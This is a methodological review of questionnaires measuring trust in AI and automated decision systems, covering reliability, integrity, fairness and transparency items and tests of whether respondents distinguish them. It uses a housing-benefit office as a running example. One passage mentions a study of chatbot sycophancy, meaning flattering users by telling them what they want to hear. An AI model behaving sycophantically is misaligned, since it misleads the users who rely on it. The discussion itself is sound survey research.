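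Two programs can each be right 95% of the time but differ in how consistently they decide. One always gets the same 5% of files wrong, while the other has a 5% chance of error each time it processes a file. If the office runs the same file twice, the first program always gives the same decision, but the second gives two different decisions with a probability of 2 × .05 × .95 = .095. Someone wrongly refused by the first program gains nothing by reapplying, whereas with the second they have a 95% chance of success. However, an auditor can find and correct the first program's mistakes much more easily.

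A third difficulty arises if the city updates the software every month. Each version may be more accurate than the last and treat all of that month's applicants alike, yet someone refused in March could be accepted in April with the same documents. She should then give a low rating to "functions the same way each time I use it", even though the software has improved. Some changes are also necessary. If the council raises the income limit in January, a program that kept applying the December limit would be consistent but would make some wrong decisions.

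Some questionnaires combine reliability and accuracy in one item, so respondents can't rate them separately. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a guide to evaluating systems that explain their outputs, recommends a trust scale that includes an item saying the tool is "very reliable" and that one can "count on it to be correct all the time". A respondent who thinks the software never breaks down but gets one case in twenty wrong has no good answer. The item is still in use, for example in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). An older scale reprinted in the same guide has a similar fault. It asks whether a tool is reliable and whether the respondent thinks it is safe, but the answers only range from not at all safe to completely safe.

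### Madsen and Gregor's scale

In 2000, Madsen and Gregor published a scale of trust in computers, meant for programs that advise a person who then makes the decision. The scale has 25 items, five for each of five dimensions: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. Faith is a willingness to believe the system's advice without knowing that it is correct, and personal attachment includes liking the system and expecting to miss it.

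According to Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, Madsen and Gregor used "perceived reliability" to mean the system's repeated, consistent functioning. Two of the five items fit this meaning closely: the system responds the same way under the same conditions at different times, and it "analyzes problems consistently". A third mentions reliability directly ("The system performs reliably"), and a fourth, "I can rely on the system to function properly", concerns dependability. The fifth is that the system always provides the advice the user needs to make a decision. Apart from the word "always", this item is closer to McKnight's functionality, because a perfectly consistent system may lack the advice a user needs.

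None of these five items covers predictability. Madsen and Gregor put it under understandability, in an item about knowing what will happen next time because one understands how the system behaves. Two studies can therefore both report "perceived reliability" when only one of them included a question about predictability.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* reports a high alpha (.94) for the scale but finds some of the reliability items redundant. Researchers continue to use them. *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects* (2026) kept all five items and replaced "the system" with "Copilot", a programming assistant. The items work for people who decide what to do with a tool's output. In the housing office, they would suit the clerk who handles appeals better than the applicant, who receives a decision but no advice.

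### How reliability became "performance"

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and colleagues (2017) studied how false alarms and missed alarms affect people's dependence on a warning system. They needed a questionnaire that matched Lee and See's three bases of trust, so they took three of Madsen and Gregor's dimensions, renamed them and lightly reworded their items. They left out technical competence and personal attachment.

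*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reprints the fifteen items in a version about a robot that stacks blocks. Its headings also list the related qualities from other theories.

| Madsen and Gregor's dimension | New name | Related qualities in the heading | What the items are about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived reliability | Performance | Predictability; ability | Completing the task reliably, consistently and adequately |
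| Perceived understandability | Process | Dependability; integrity | Predicting the robot and understanding why it acted as it did |
| Faith | Purpose | Faith; benevolence | Believing the robot will succeed even when one is unsure |

The headings don't describe the items well. The performance items are under "Predictability", but the two statements about predicting the robot are among the process items. "Ability" is also a heading, although the items on technical competence are no longer included. Cui and colleagues object that reliability is only part of performance and can't represent all of it.

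The word "integrity" is even more misleading, because none of the five process items concerns honesty, fairness or whether the robot follows acceptable principles. One item is "I understand why the robot completed the task in that manner", but someone can understand a rule and think it unjust. An applicant who objects to benefit software counting her late husband's pension as income could score high on process because she understands that rule. A researcher who reported her score as perceived integrity would be reporting the opposite of her opinion. When Cui and colleagues built their own scale from Lee and See's model, they added a separate item on integrity after experts had reviewed the first draft.

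The new names do correspond to some difference in how people answer. Zahedi and colleagues gave participants good or bad news about the robot in scenarios that concerned its performance, its process or its purpose. In the process scenario, people who had received good news scored 0.75 standard deviations higher on process than those who had received bad news, while the difference in performance scores was small and not statistically significant. In the performance scenario, the two groups differed on every score, by 3.39 standard deviations for performance, 3.22 for purpose and 1.57 for process. Each comparison involved only about forty people, but they seem to give a robot that visibly does its job badly lower scores on everything, including items that have little to do with how well it works. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*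 found that scores from this questionnaire were only weakly related to those from the Trust in Automation Scale, so the questionnaire can't simply replace that scale.

### Asking for a number

A respondent who "somewhat agrees" that software is reliable might expect two mistakes in a hundred cases or twenty. Surveys can instead ask how often the system will behave in a certain way. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) describes a questionnaire by Kristin Schaefer in which respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be dependable, reliable, unresponsive and so on. The format suits some words better than others. *Metrics for Explainable AI* questions whether it makes sense to give the percentage of the time that a machine acts consistently, since a machine that does so only some of the time isn't consistent.

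Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, asked 3,086 people about such errors in a representative household survey in Germany. Interviewers first described the Schufa, the German agency that rates people's creditworthiness. They then asked respondents to imagine 100 insolvent people and say how many the Schufa would mistakenly rate as solvent, and how many such mistakes would be acceptable at most. They asked the same two questions about solvent people rated as insolvent.

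Respondents then answered similar questions about assessing whether an offender would reoffend, whether a job applicant was suitable and whether an insured person lived healthily. A random half were told that a computer program made these three assessments, and the other half that a human expert did.

On average, people expected about one in four algorithmic decisions to be wrong, but would accept an error rate of only 5% to 7%. They expected the fewest errors in credit scoring. Their estimates for algorithms and experts did not differ overall, although they expected a hiring algorithm to overlook about five fewer suitable applicants in a hundred than a personnel manager would.

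Rebitschek and colleagues also compared the estimates with the real systems' accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is .5 for a system that is no better than chance at separating, for example, defaulters from other borrowers, and 1 for a perfect system. They converted each respondent's two error estimates into an approximate AUC, which equals 1 minus the mean of the two error rates. A respondent who expects 30 errors of one type and 10 of the other in each hundred gets an AUC of .80.

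| | Credit scoring (Schufa) | Reoffending (COMPAS, used in US courts) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported AUC of the system | .81 | .68 |
| Mean AUC implied by respondents' estimates | .80 | .75 |
| Respondents who overestimated accuracy | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| Respondents who underestimated it | 33.0% | 24.9% |

Rebitschek and colleagues conclude that most people underestimate the errors of both systems. This is right for reoffending, but for credit scoring fewer than half do, and the average estimate almost exactly matches the reported figure. The comparison is also rough, because the Schufa supplied its own figure and because a published AUC usually covers every cutoff the system could use, while a respondent's two answers describe only one. An AUC calculated from a single cutoff is normally lower, so the method may undercount the people who expect too much.

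These questions have advantages over agreement items. A researcher can check the answers against the system. The questions also separate what people expect from what they would accept, and wrongful refusals from wrongful approvals. But respondents may not realise what their numbers imply. About 21 in 1,000 people in Germany default within a year. At the error rates respondents called acceptable, the Schufa would correctly flag 20 of these 21 and wrongly flag 58 of the other 979, so most of the people it flagged would be creditworthy.

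An expected error rate is a belief about accuracy, so respondents should give the same answer for two programs that are each right 95% of the time, even if one is less consistent. To learn about consistency, the interviewer would need to ask another question, such as how many of 100 people would get a different result if they applied again with the same documents.

### Judging from one decision

The students McKnight surveyed had used Oracle Developer in their courses, so they could answer items containing "each time I use it" from memory. *Metrics for Explainable AI* states that its recommended scale assumes considerable experience with the system. A benefit applicant usually has only one letter to judge from, and so lacks the experience these questions rely on.

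A single decision gives the person it concerns a little evidence about the software's accuracy. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the software is right 95% of the time and that it is right 75% of the time. If she somehow learns that her decision was correct, the probability that the software is 95% accurate rises only from 50% to .95 / (.95 + .75) = 56%. If she learns that it was wrong, the probability falls to .05 / (.05 + .25) = 17%. A wrong decision should therefore change her mind much more than a correct one. She learns nothing about consistency, because judging it requires comparing at least two decisions.

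*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested whether seeing several answers to the same question affects people's trust in a language model. Models such as GPT-4, which the study used, choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Nineteen participants, nearly all graduate students, each saw one answer in some conditions and ten in others, and filled in Madsen and Gregor's trust items. The scores did not differ significantly, but with so few participants the study could have detected only a large effect.

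The interviews were more informative. Participants found it hard to judge the model's reliability from a single answer, though one said they were more inclined to trust a single answer because they had nothing to compare it with. When given ten answers, several participants took agreement among them as a sign of accuracy. One said that after getting the same main answer repeatedly, they wouldn't even check Google. Inferring accuracy from agreement fails when a system repeats its mistakes, as a logic puzzle in the study illustrates. Participants had to work out which of three girls had an elder brother. The correct answer was Clarissa, but eight of the ten printed answers began by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family.

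Experience may also affect how many qualities people distinguish. Cui and colleagues found two dimensions of trust when respondents rated products they had not used, such as highly automated cars, and three when they rated familiar ones, such as phone navigation. This fits the idea that people without experience answer from a more general impression, but it is only suggestive because the products also differed.

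An applicant's rating may influence whether she appeals even if it is based on one decision, but the answer options can hide how little evidence she has. In the scale from *Metrics for Explainable AI*, the middle option is "I'm neutral about it", which scores 3 out of 5. An applicant who has no idea whether the software is reliable would probably choose it, and so might a clerk who has seen the software get hundreds of cases right and hundreds wrong.

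## Perceived integrity

Suppose the housing benefit software always suspends payments to anyone who misses an office appointment, whatever the reason. A woman who missed hers because she was in hospital could truthfully call the software very reliable and still be furious about the suspension. She objects to the principle behind the rule, so her complaint concerns integrity.

### Adherence and acceptability

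Mayer and colleagues define integrity as adherence to a set of principles that the person judging finds acceptable. They cite McFall, who holds that following some set of principles is enough for personal integrity, but that moral integrity also requires the principles to be acceptable. If adherence alone were enough, a company committed to profit at all costs would count as having high integrity, because it always follows its principle. The definition still allows someone who shares that principle to rate the company highly.

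Consistency alone is therefore not enough. Mayer and colleagues grant that inconsistent behaviour makes people wonder what values a party holds, but note that a party may be consistently self-serving. Software has no interests of its own, but the city saves money each time the appointment rule applies. Greater reliability would not have helped the hospital patient, who might have kept her benefit if the program had sometimes lost track of appointments.

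Her neighbour may think that strict rules keep cheats out and that the appointment rule is acceptable. The two women disagree about the software's integrity even though they agree on every fact about it. A survey average therefore depends on the respondents' principles as well as on the system. If people who accept the rule rate the software's integrity at 6 out of 7 and people who reject it choose 2, the mean is 4.4 in a city where 60% accept the rule and 3.2 in a city where 30% do, even if both cities run the same program in the same way.

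The office could also have an acceptable principle but fail to adhere to it. For example, it might promise on its website that nobody will lose benefits without a chance to explain, while its software suspends people first. The patient would again give a low rating. Mayer and colleagues argue that when people evaluate trustworthiness, the level of integrity they perceive matters, not the reasons behind that perception. An office that wants to act on a low score still needs to know the reasons, because they determine whether it must change its rule or start keeping its promise.

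According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge integrity from a party's past actions, credible reports from others, signs of a strong sense of justice, and the match between words and deeds. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties but learn about benevolence mainly by dealing with the party themselves. An applicant who hears from the office once a year may remain in that early stage.

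People can also see high benevolence and low integrity in the same system, or the reverse. Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, imagine a bank whose AI favours married people in mortgage decisions. A married couple who oppose discrimination against single people could see low integrity in the system but high benevolence toward themselves. If the AI instead favoured underrepresented groups, an applicant from outside those groups could see high integrity and low benevolence. These applicants judge the system by a principle that covers everyone, even when it works against them. The hospital patient may be doing the same, or she may object only because the rule hurt her. An item such as "The software treated me well" would not show which.

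### The system's conduct

Software doesn't adopt principles or feel bound by them. Researchers who hold that only people can be trusted would deny that software can have integrity, and McKnight and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about reliability instead. Others have kept the word "integrity", but some use it to mean the system's conduct, some the honesty of the people behind the system, and some a human quality that users see in the machine.

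Conduct can be truthful or even-handed without any intention behind it. In this sense, the benefit software has integrity if its letters give the real reason for a refusal and it treats people in the same position alike. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), which develops a questionnaire, defines integrity as truthfulness and non-deception. Under integrity, Singh and Mayer list several questions about an AI system's conduct, such as whether it gives truthful justifications for its decisions and whether it computes fairness figures honestly, without altering the criteria.

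An auditor can check this kind of conduct, for example by comparing the reasons given in 500 refusal letters with the rules that actually led to the refusals, then running the files again with only the applicants' names changed.

Thinking of integrity as conduct may also explain why people sometimes rate a computer above a human. Höddinghaus, Sondern and Hertel (2020), in *The automation of leadership functions*, gave 333 workers hypothetical scenarios in which either a person or a computer made decisions about discipline or mentoring. The workers rated the computer higher on integrity and transparency, and the person higher on benevolence and adaptability. If they had taken integrity to require a conscience, the computer should have scored lower on it. They probably assumed that a program has no favourites, but that is an expectation about computers in general, and workers who had dealt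 with a particular system might answer differently.

Integrity scores can easily end up partly measuring accuracy. If a letter states the wrong income because the software misread a payslip, the statement is false, but nobody has lied. If a human official had written the letter, the applicant would want to know whether he knew the right figure. She has no similar way to tell an error from a deception in software, so she may rate it as less honest after any mistake she notices.

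Equal treatment has a similar problem, because it can mean only that a rule is applied consistently. The appointment rule treats everyone who misses an appointment alike. The auditor would find that the letters give the true reason and that changing the names doesn't change the decisions. The patient would still think the rule unjust, and honest and equal treatment would satisfy her only if she also accepted the rule.

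In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) ask whose values an AI system should conform to. They report that the dominant answer is fundamental human rights, but doubt that existing human rights frameworks fully cover new problems such as predictive policing.

### The people and organisation behind the system

Singh and Mayer attribute integrity to the technology and the organisation together, and say it depends on how well the combination respects "societal and legal norms". They argue that Mayer's model applies to groups and organisations as well as individuals, and that an AI system in use is "simply a technologically enhanced system of people".

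Singh and Mayer contrast this with the intentional stance, which explains a machine by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. For example, one can say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and intends to warm it. This helps to find faults, since a thermostat that heats a warm room has a false "belief" and probably a broken sensor. They accept that such language makes it natural to speak of a machine's integrity, but object that it hides the people and organisations who shape how the machine treats anyone, such as whoever decided in the housing office that a hospital stay was no excuse.

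Amugongo and colleagues put the responsibility even more firmly on people, arguing that trust in AI is possible only if those who design, deploy and govern it act with integrity. For developers, this means disclosing training data, keeping audit trails and doing what is morally right even where the law doesn't require it. They also warn that calling technology trustworthy can obscure the responsibility of the people and institutions involved.

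Some evidence suggests that people hold the human they deal with responsible. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 participants plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some conditions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and in some of those an AI assistant visibly caught the mistake. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule. The adviser's mistakes lowered trust in the adviser, but the AI's corrections did not raise trust in the AI. The finding concerns trust in general rather than integrity, and the participants dealt with an adviser, whereas a benefit applicant may have only a letter, with no obvious person to hold responsible.

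A survey respondent rating a system's integrity may have to choose which of several organisations to judge. Singh and Mayer give the example of a hire car, which one company builds, another owns and a third maintains, while the customer drives it. An applicant who thinks the benefit office is honest but the firm that wrote its software is greedy can't express both opinions in a single rating of "the system".

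The organisation's integrity can also differ from the system's conduct. An honest office may run software that disadvantages some group without anybody there knowing. A favourable survey about the office and an unfavourable audit of the software would then both be correct. Surveys can easily overlook the organisation. Singh and Mayer's own integrity questions are about what "the AI" computes, avoids, provides and reveals, and only one concerns what people should build into it.

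### A human quality seen in a machine

Respondents may also rate a program's integrity because they treat it as they would a person. Benbasat and Wang (2005), in *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents*, concluded from a laboratory experiment that consumers treat these shopping programs as "social actors" and perceive benevolence and integrity in them. On this view, a researcher needn't decide whether software can really have integrity, because people's belief that it does can affect what they do.

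A rating doesn't prove that the respondent held the belief before the survey. Someone who has never wondered whether software is honest will usually still tick a box if a questionnaire offers seven. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire for measuring trust in people, robots and other agents, lets respondents mark any word "Does Not Fit" instead of rating it. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, report that simpler robots routinely get more of these answers, especially on moral words.

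Giving respondents the option not to rate honesty can change a result considerably. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants think that honesty doesn't apply to software, and the other 60 give it a mean rating of 5.5. With the option, the result is a mean of 5.5 from 60 people, with 40 recorded as declining to rate. Without it, the 40 may well choose the midpoint of 4, which would lower the mean to 4.9 and make the whole group look mildly favourable.

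*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a survey of Africans, asked respondents what trust meant to them in an open question that did not mention AI. Answers tended to combine words suited to systems with moral words such as honesty, integrity and respect. One respondent did separate the two, wanting a person to be good and honest and a thing to be "safe and reliable", which is close to McKnight's division.

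People may see integrity in software for reasons other than its seeming human. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. Participants mostly disagreed with statements such as "The AI assistant feels like a person" (mean 2.61 out of 7), yet their mean rating of its integrity was 4.81. Among participants who found the assistant equally intelligent, those who found it one standard deviation more humanlike rated its benevolence about a third of a standard deviation higher. They rated its integrity only .07 standard deviations higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Perceived intelligence predicted integrity much better, with a coefficient of .49.

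These results count against the simplest version of the idea, in which people consciously take the assistant for a kind of person and then judge its character. They don't rule out a less conscious version. Mao and colleagues cite research on computers as social actors, which holds that people apply social expectations with little deliberation, and someone could do that while denying that the assistant feels like a person. The ratings also come from a single survey, so they can't show what caused what.

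### What the items ask

The choice of questionnaire partly determines which of these meanings a survey measures. In 2002, McKnight and colleagues published a scale for online vendors, using a legal advice website. Two studies from 2026 adapt it to AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses it for a system that checks factual claims, and Zhou, Tu and colleagues, in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, use it for AI assistants as a source of health information. Mao and colleagues took their items from Wang and Benbasat's work on shopping programs. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) introduced the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory (METI) for human experts. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the words in the second version of the MDMT.

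| Party rated | Integrity wording | Meaning it most readily suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Legal-advice website | Truthful, honest, sincere, keeps its commitments | Integrity of the organisation |
| Fact-checking system | Honest, truthful | Conduct |
| AI assistants for health information | Honest | Conduct or a human quality |
| AI assistant on Reddit | Unbiased, honest, has integrity | Conduct, except for the last, which is open |
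| Human expert (METI) | Sincere, honest, just, fair | Human character and values |
| Robot (MDMT, "Ethical" group) | Ethical, principled, moral, has integrity | A human quality |

Respondents were unlikely to be confused about whom they were rating on the legal-advice website, because the site and its vendor had the same name. A vendor can make commitments and break them. Neither 2026 adaptation includes the item about commitments, which makes sense for a program that makes none. But that item would be among the most useful for rating the benefit office, because the office publishes promises that applicants can compare with their letters.

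The adapted items also differ in their referent, the party an item is about. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rate honesty by whether the AI system is honest, but benevolence by whether it "was developed with good intentions", which is a judgment of its developers. A difference between the two scores could therefore reflect different opinions of two parties rather than of two qualities. Zhou and colleagues ask whether AI assistants are interested in the user's well-being and "not just their own interests", which presupposes that the assistants have interests. Another of their items is about willingness to use the hospital or clinic backing the technology.

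Zhou and colleagues found that people who read detailed information about AI's risks had a lower overall trust score than people who saw only a standard disclaimer (2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale). They conclude that the information reduced belief in the assistants' competence, integrity and benevolence. However, they averaged the three beliefs before testing them, so the honesty ratings may have fallen less than the others. Honesty is one of eleven items in the score, and a participant who went from full agreement that the assistants are honest to full disagreement would lower her score by 4/11, or .36, which is less than the .40 difference between the groups.

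METI and the MDMT are more thorough, but their integrity groups have no word in common. METI counts "sincere" as integrity, whereas the MDMT puts it in a separate group called "Transparent". "Moral" and "ethical" are central to the MDMT's integrity group, but METI puts them under benevolence because that is how responses grouped in Hendriks and colleagues' study. Hendriks and colleagues add that even their four integrity words may mix an expert's values ("just", "fair") with good character ("honest").

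Researchers sometimes combine ratings of different moral qualities into one score, which can conceal a conflict between them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, measures "moral trust" in a chatbot as a composite of six words or phrases, rated from 0 to 7. A user who finds the chatbot kind but insincere might give 6 for "considerate" and "has goodwill", 3 for "moral", and 2 for "truthful", "genuine" and "has integrity". Her mean would be 3.5, the middle of the scale, even though she definitely thinks the chatbot flatters her.

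None of the six sets directly measures whether respondents accept the principles the system follows. "Principled" covers adherence, but people can adhere to principles that others reject. Honesty items measure adherence to one principle that nearly everyone accepts. The hospital patient could rate the software as completely honest, since her letter truthfully explained why it had suspended her benefit. "Just" and "fair" come closest to her objection. A survey of benefit applicants could measure adherence and acceptance separately with plainly worded items, such as "The office keeps to the rules it has published" and "I find the rules it applies acceptable".

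### Fairness and lack of bias

Researchers treat fairness in three ways. Mayer and colleagues count it as part of integrity, along with promise-keeping and consistency, and METI's integrity items likewise include "just" and "fair". Kares treats unequal results as possible evidence about trustworthiness. Höddinghaus and colleagues treat perceived fairness as one of the outcomes that trust predicts.

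All three can be right, because "fair" may describe a rule or a set of results, and because judgements of fairness can follow from trust as well as lead to it. The acceptability condition already covers whether the appointment rule is fair, so a separate fairness score for the rule would largely repeat the integrity score. A fairness score for results would measure something else. Singh and Mayer define fairness by how a system distributes desirable outcomes, such as parity between demographic groups, and cross it with ability, benevolence and integrity. If a bank's AI produces unequal results because it alters the criteria by which it computes fairness, that is a failure of integrity. It is not one if the cause is that the AI lacks the data to judge some applicants, or that nobody programmed it to learn to help people like them.

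Unequal results are often weak evidence about integrity. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants received a preselection of candidates from a person, a system or a combination of the two. The list contained either equal numbers of men and women or, to simulate a possible violation of trust, mostly men. How strongly a mostly male list suggests bias depends on who applied. If men and women are equally suitable and apply in equal numbers, an unbiased choice of ten people will include eight or more men about 5% of the time. If 70% of the applicants are men, it will do so about 38% of the time. A respondent who sees only the list can't tell these cases apart.

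Decisions can also be unjust when their results are equal. Singh and Mayer distinguish fairness from ethics, and by ethics they mean whether the decisions favour those who deserve it. For example, the benefit software could approve the same share of applications in two districts but refuse the neediest people in both.

"Unbiased", one of the three items that Mao and colleagues use, is also ambiguous. In a survey about a shopping program, it suggests that no seller has paid to be recommended. An applicant for housing benefit, asked about the software that assesses claims, would more likely think of prejudice against a group. That software could be free of commercial influence and still disadvantage the self-employed, so the same item would measure different beliefs in the two surveys. The related word "impartial" was dropped from METI because answers to it didn't clearly fit with any of the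 three groups of items.

### Transparency

Amugongo and colleagues count transparency among the principles of integrity, together with honesty and fairness. Most of the questionnaires treat transparency separately from integrity. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* gives it its own domain, which covers explanations of how a system works and traceable sources for its output.

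In the MDMT, "transparent" means something more personal. The first version, which the HRI Scale Database reprints, had a group called "Sincere", with the words sincere, genuine, candid and authentic. The second version replaces "authentic" with "transparent" and renames the group "Transparent". For that version, 92 people sorted 41 words into piles and named the piles. Their most common name for the pile that Malle and Ullman call "Transparent" was "honest". A candid person is both transparent and honest, so the two are hard to separate in people. Software that prints its reasons is transparent in another sense, and those reasons may be false.

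This difference may explain why openness improves integrity ratings in one experiment but not clearly in another. Hendriks and colleagues asked 137 people to rate six imaginary writers of a science blog post. A neurologist who had withheld findings that contradicted his earlier results scored 2.40 out of 7 on integrity, and one who had pledged to publish all his data scored 5.93. Mao and colleagues gave some participants a panel explaining why the AI assistant had produced its output. Integrity ratings were slightly higher with the panel, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a quarter of the people who had the panel didn't report seeing an explanation.

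A scientist who publishes data that could prove him wrong takes a risk, and people can learn something about his character from that. The assistant risks nothing by showing an explanatory panel. Even so, the neurologists' scores may depend heavily on a general impression of good or bad character. A third neurologist, accused of releasing a drug without adequate research into side effects, scored 2.41 on integrity, almost the same as the one who had hidden his findings.

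Transparency is best measured as a separate belief, because it helps people judge integrity without determining what they conclude. If the office's letter to the hospital patient stated the full appointment rule, including that illness is no excuse, she would understand the decision completely, but her opinion of the office's integrity would probably fall.

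## Do respondents tell reliability and integrity apart?

The hospital patient who thought the benefit software was reliable but its appointment rule was outrageous distinguished reliability from integrity without prompting from a researcher. Other people may not, so researchers need a rule for deciding when answers about the two correlate too strongly to count as measures of different beliefs.

### Two tests of discriminant validity

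Claes Fornell and David Larcker published the older of the two usual rules in 1981. It requires each factor's average variance extracted (AVE) to be larger than the squared correlation between the two factors. The AVE is the mean of a scale's squared loadings, and a squared loading is the share of an item's variance that the factor explains. Three reliability items with loadings of .90, .80 and .70 therefore have an AVE of (.81 + .64 + .49) / 3 = .65. The squared correlation is the share of variance the two factors have in common, and a factor should have more in common with its own items than with another factor. Most researchers make the equivalent comparison between the square root of the AVE and the correlation. The square root of .65 is about .80, so these reliability items pass if their factor correlates with integrity at .60 but fail at .85.

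In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, Choung, David and Ross (2022) surveyed 640 American adults about "smart technologies", using three items on benevolence, three on integrity and five on competence. An exploratory factor analysis did not separate benevolence from integrity. The items on both formed one factor, which the researchers called human-like trust, and the competence items formed a second, which they called functionality trust.

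Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, gave the same items to 403 American adults, who rated a chatbot after reading a short description of it. They first tried a model with separate factors for benevolence, integrity and competence. Benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, so they shared 93% of their variance. This was more than the average variance they explained in their own items, which was 66% for benevolence and 81% for integrity (square roots of AVE .814 and .899), so Liu and colleagues merged them. Fit indices alone would not have settled whether to merge the factors, because the three-factor model fitted almost exactly as well as the two-factor model (CFI .957 against .955, RMSEA .107 against .106).

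This merger is not evidence against the distinction between reliability and integrity, because the items for each loaded mainly on different factors. Choung and colleagues counted "Smart technologies are reliable" and "Smart technologies are dependable" as competence items. Both loaded strongly on functionality trust (.92 and .84) and close to zero on human-like trust. The integrity items loaded between .60 and .82 on human-like trust. The weakest of them, about keeping commitments and delivering on promises, also loaded at .29 on functionality trust, which makes sense because a machine has to work to deliver what it promises.

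The newer rule uses the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which researchers can calculate from the correlations between items without fitting a factor model:

HTMT = mean correlation between items of different scales / √(mean correlation within the first scale × mean correlation within the second scale)

Suppose the city's reliability items correlate at .70 with one another, its integrity items at .60, and items from different scales at .50. HTMT is then .50 / √(.70 × .60) = .77. It is higher than .50 because the division roughly corrects for careless answers and odd wordings, which weaken every correlation, including those within a scale. HTMT therefore estimates how strongly the two beliefs would correlate without these errors.

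Researchers disagree about the limit. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* uses .85. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, use .80 and also want the ratio's confidence interval to stay below it. The choice can change the result. In Choung's survey, scores for human-like trust and functionality trust correlated at .75. A similar correction for measurement error, dividing by the square root of the product of their alphas (.92 and .91), gives .82, which would pass under the .85 limit but fail under .80.

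The HTMT and Fornell-Larcker tests can also contradict each other. In the Chinese study, three items on whether generative AI tools are capable and consistent had an AVE of .468 in one analysis, the square root of which is .68. Their HTMT with a set of transparency items was .708, well below the .85 cutoff, but the pair failed the Fornell-Larcker test. A correlation of about .7 is not especially strong, and the pair failed largely because the capability items were weak. Repetitive items make the Fornell-Larcker test easier to pass. If the items within each scale were near-copies of one another, the reliability and integrity scales might each have an AVE of .90, and the two factors could correlate at .94 and still pass.

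### Studies in which the two beliefs separate

In *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?* (2008), Lankton and McKnight analysed how 362 students who used Facebook rated it on 24 items. The items covered six beliefs: functionality, reliability and helpfulness, and the three beliefs about people that McKnight pairs with them. They then compared seven models of how the answers might group together. Three of these keep the six beliefs but add broader factors to explain the correlations among them.

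| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate beliefs | .945 | .070 |
| One factor for all items | .441 | .214 |
| Two factors: technology beliefs and beliefs about people | .534 | .196 |
| Three factors, one for each of McKnight's pairs | .676 | .164 |
| Six beliefs with one broader factor behind them | .932 | .075 |
| Six beliefs with two broader factors (technology, people) | .934 | .075 |
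| Six beliefs with three broader factors (one for each pair) | .941 | .071 |

The model with six separate beliefs fitted best. Reliability and integrity correlated at .51, so they shared about a quarter of their variance. The correlation was lower than the square roots of their AVEs (.82 and .90), which meets the Fornell-Larcker test, and lower than the AVEs themselves (.67 and .82), which meets a stricter version. Merging each of McKnight's pairs into one factor gave a poor fit, and reliability correlated about as strongly with functionality (.53) as with integrity, so the students did not treat reliability as simply the technological form of integrity.

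The layout of the questionnaire probably contributed to this result. Each group of items came under a heading that named the quality, such as "I believe MySNW.com is reliable" (MySNW.com stood for the respondent's own site). A student who agreed with the heading could tick the same number for all five statements below it, then decide again at the next heading. Answers within each group would then be more alike than answers from different groups, even if the student had never distinguished the qualities before reading the headings.

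Lankton and McKnight acknowledge that they studied only one sample and one technology. They also note that the models with broader factors fitted adequately, so a single overall opinion of Facebook could underlie all six beliefs. As further evidence that the beliefs are distinct, they report how each correlates with the intention to keep using Facebook. The correlations help to separate functionality (.39) from reliability (.18), but the correlation for integrity (.22) is so close to that for reliability that it provides little evidence that respondents tell those two apart.

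Comparing technologies would give better evidence of that kind. If two sets of items measure the same belief, they should predict people's other answers about equally well, whatever the technology. *Technology, Humanness, and Trust* (Lankton, McKnight and Tripp, 2015) compared two technologies that users perceived as differing in how human they were. The earlier *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (Tripp, McKnight and Lankton, 2011) had classed Facebook as high in humanness, a recommendation agent as medium and the database program Microsoft Access as low. In the 2015 study, beliefs of the kind people hold about other people, including integrity, had stronger effects on outcomes when the technology seemed more human, while beliefs about how a system works, including reliability, had stronger effects when it seemed less human. This result is hard to explain if the two sets of items measure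 one thing. But each set combines three beliefs, so the difference may have come from benevolence or competence rather than integrity.

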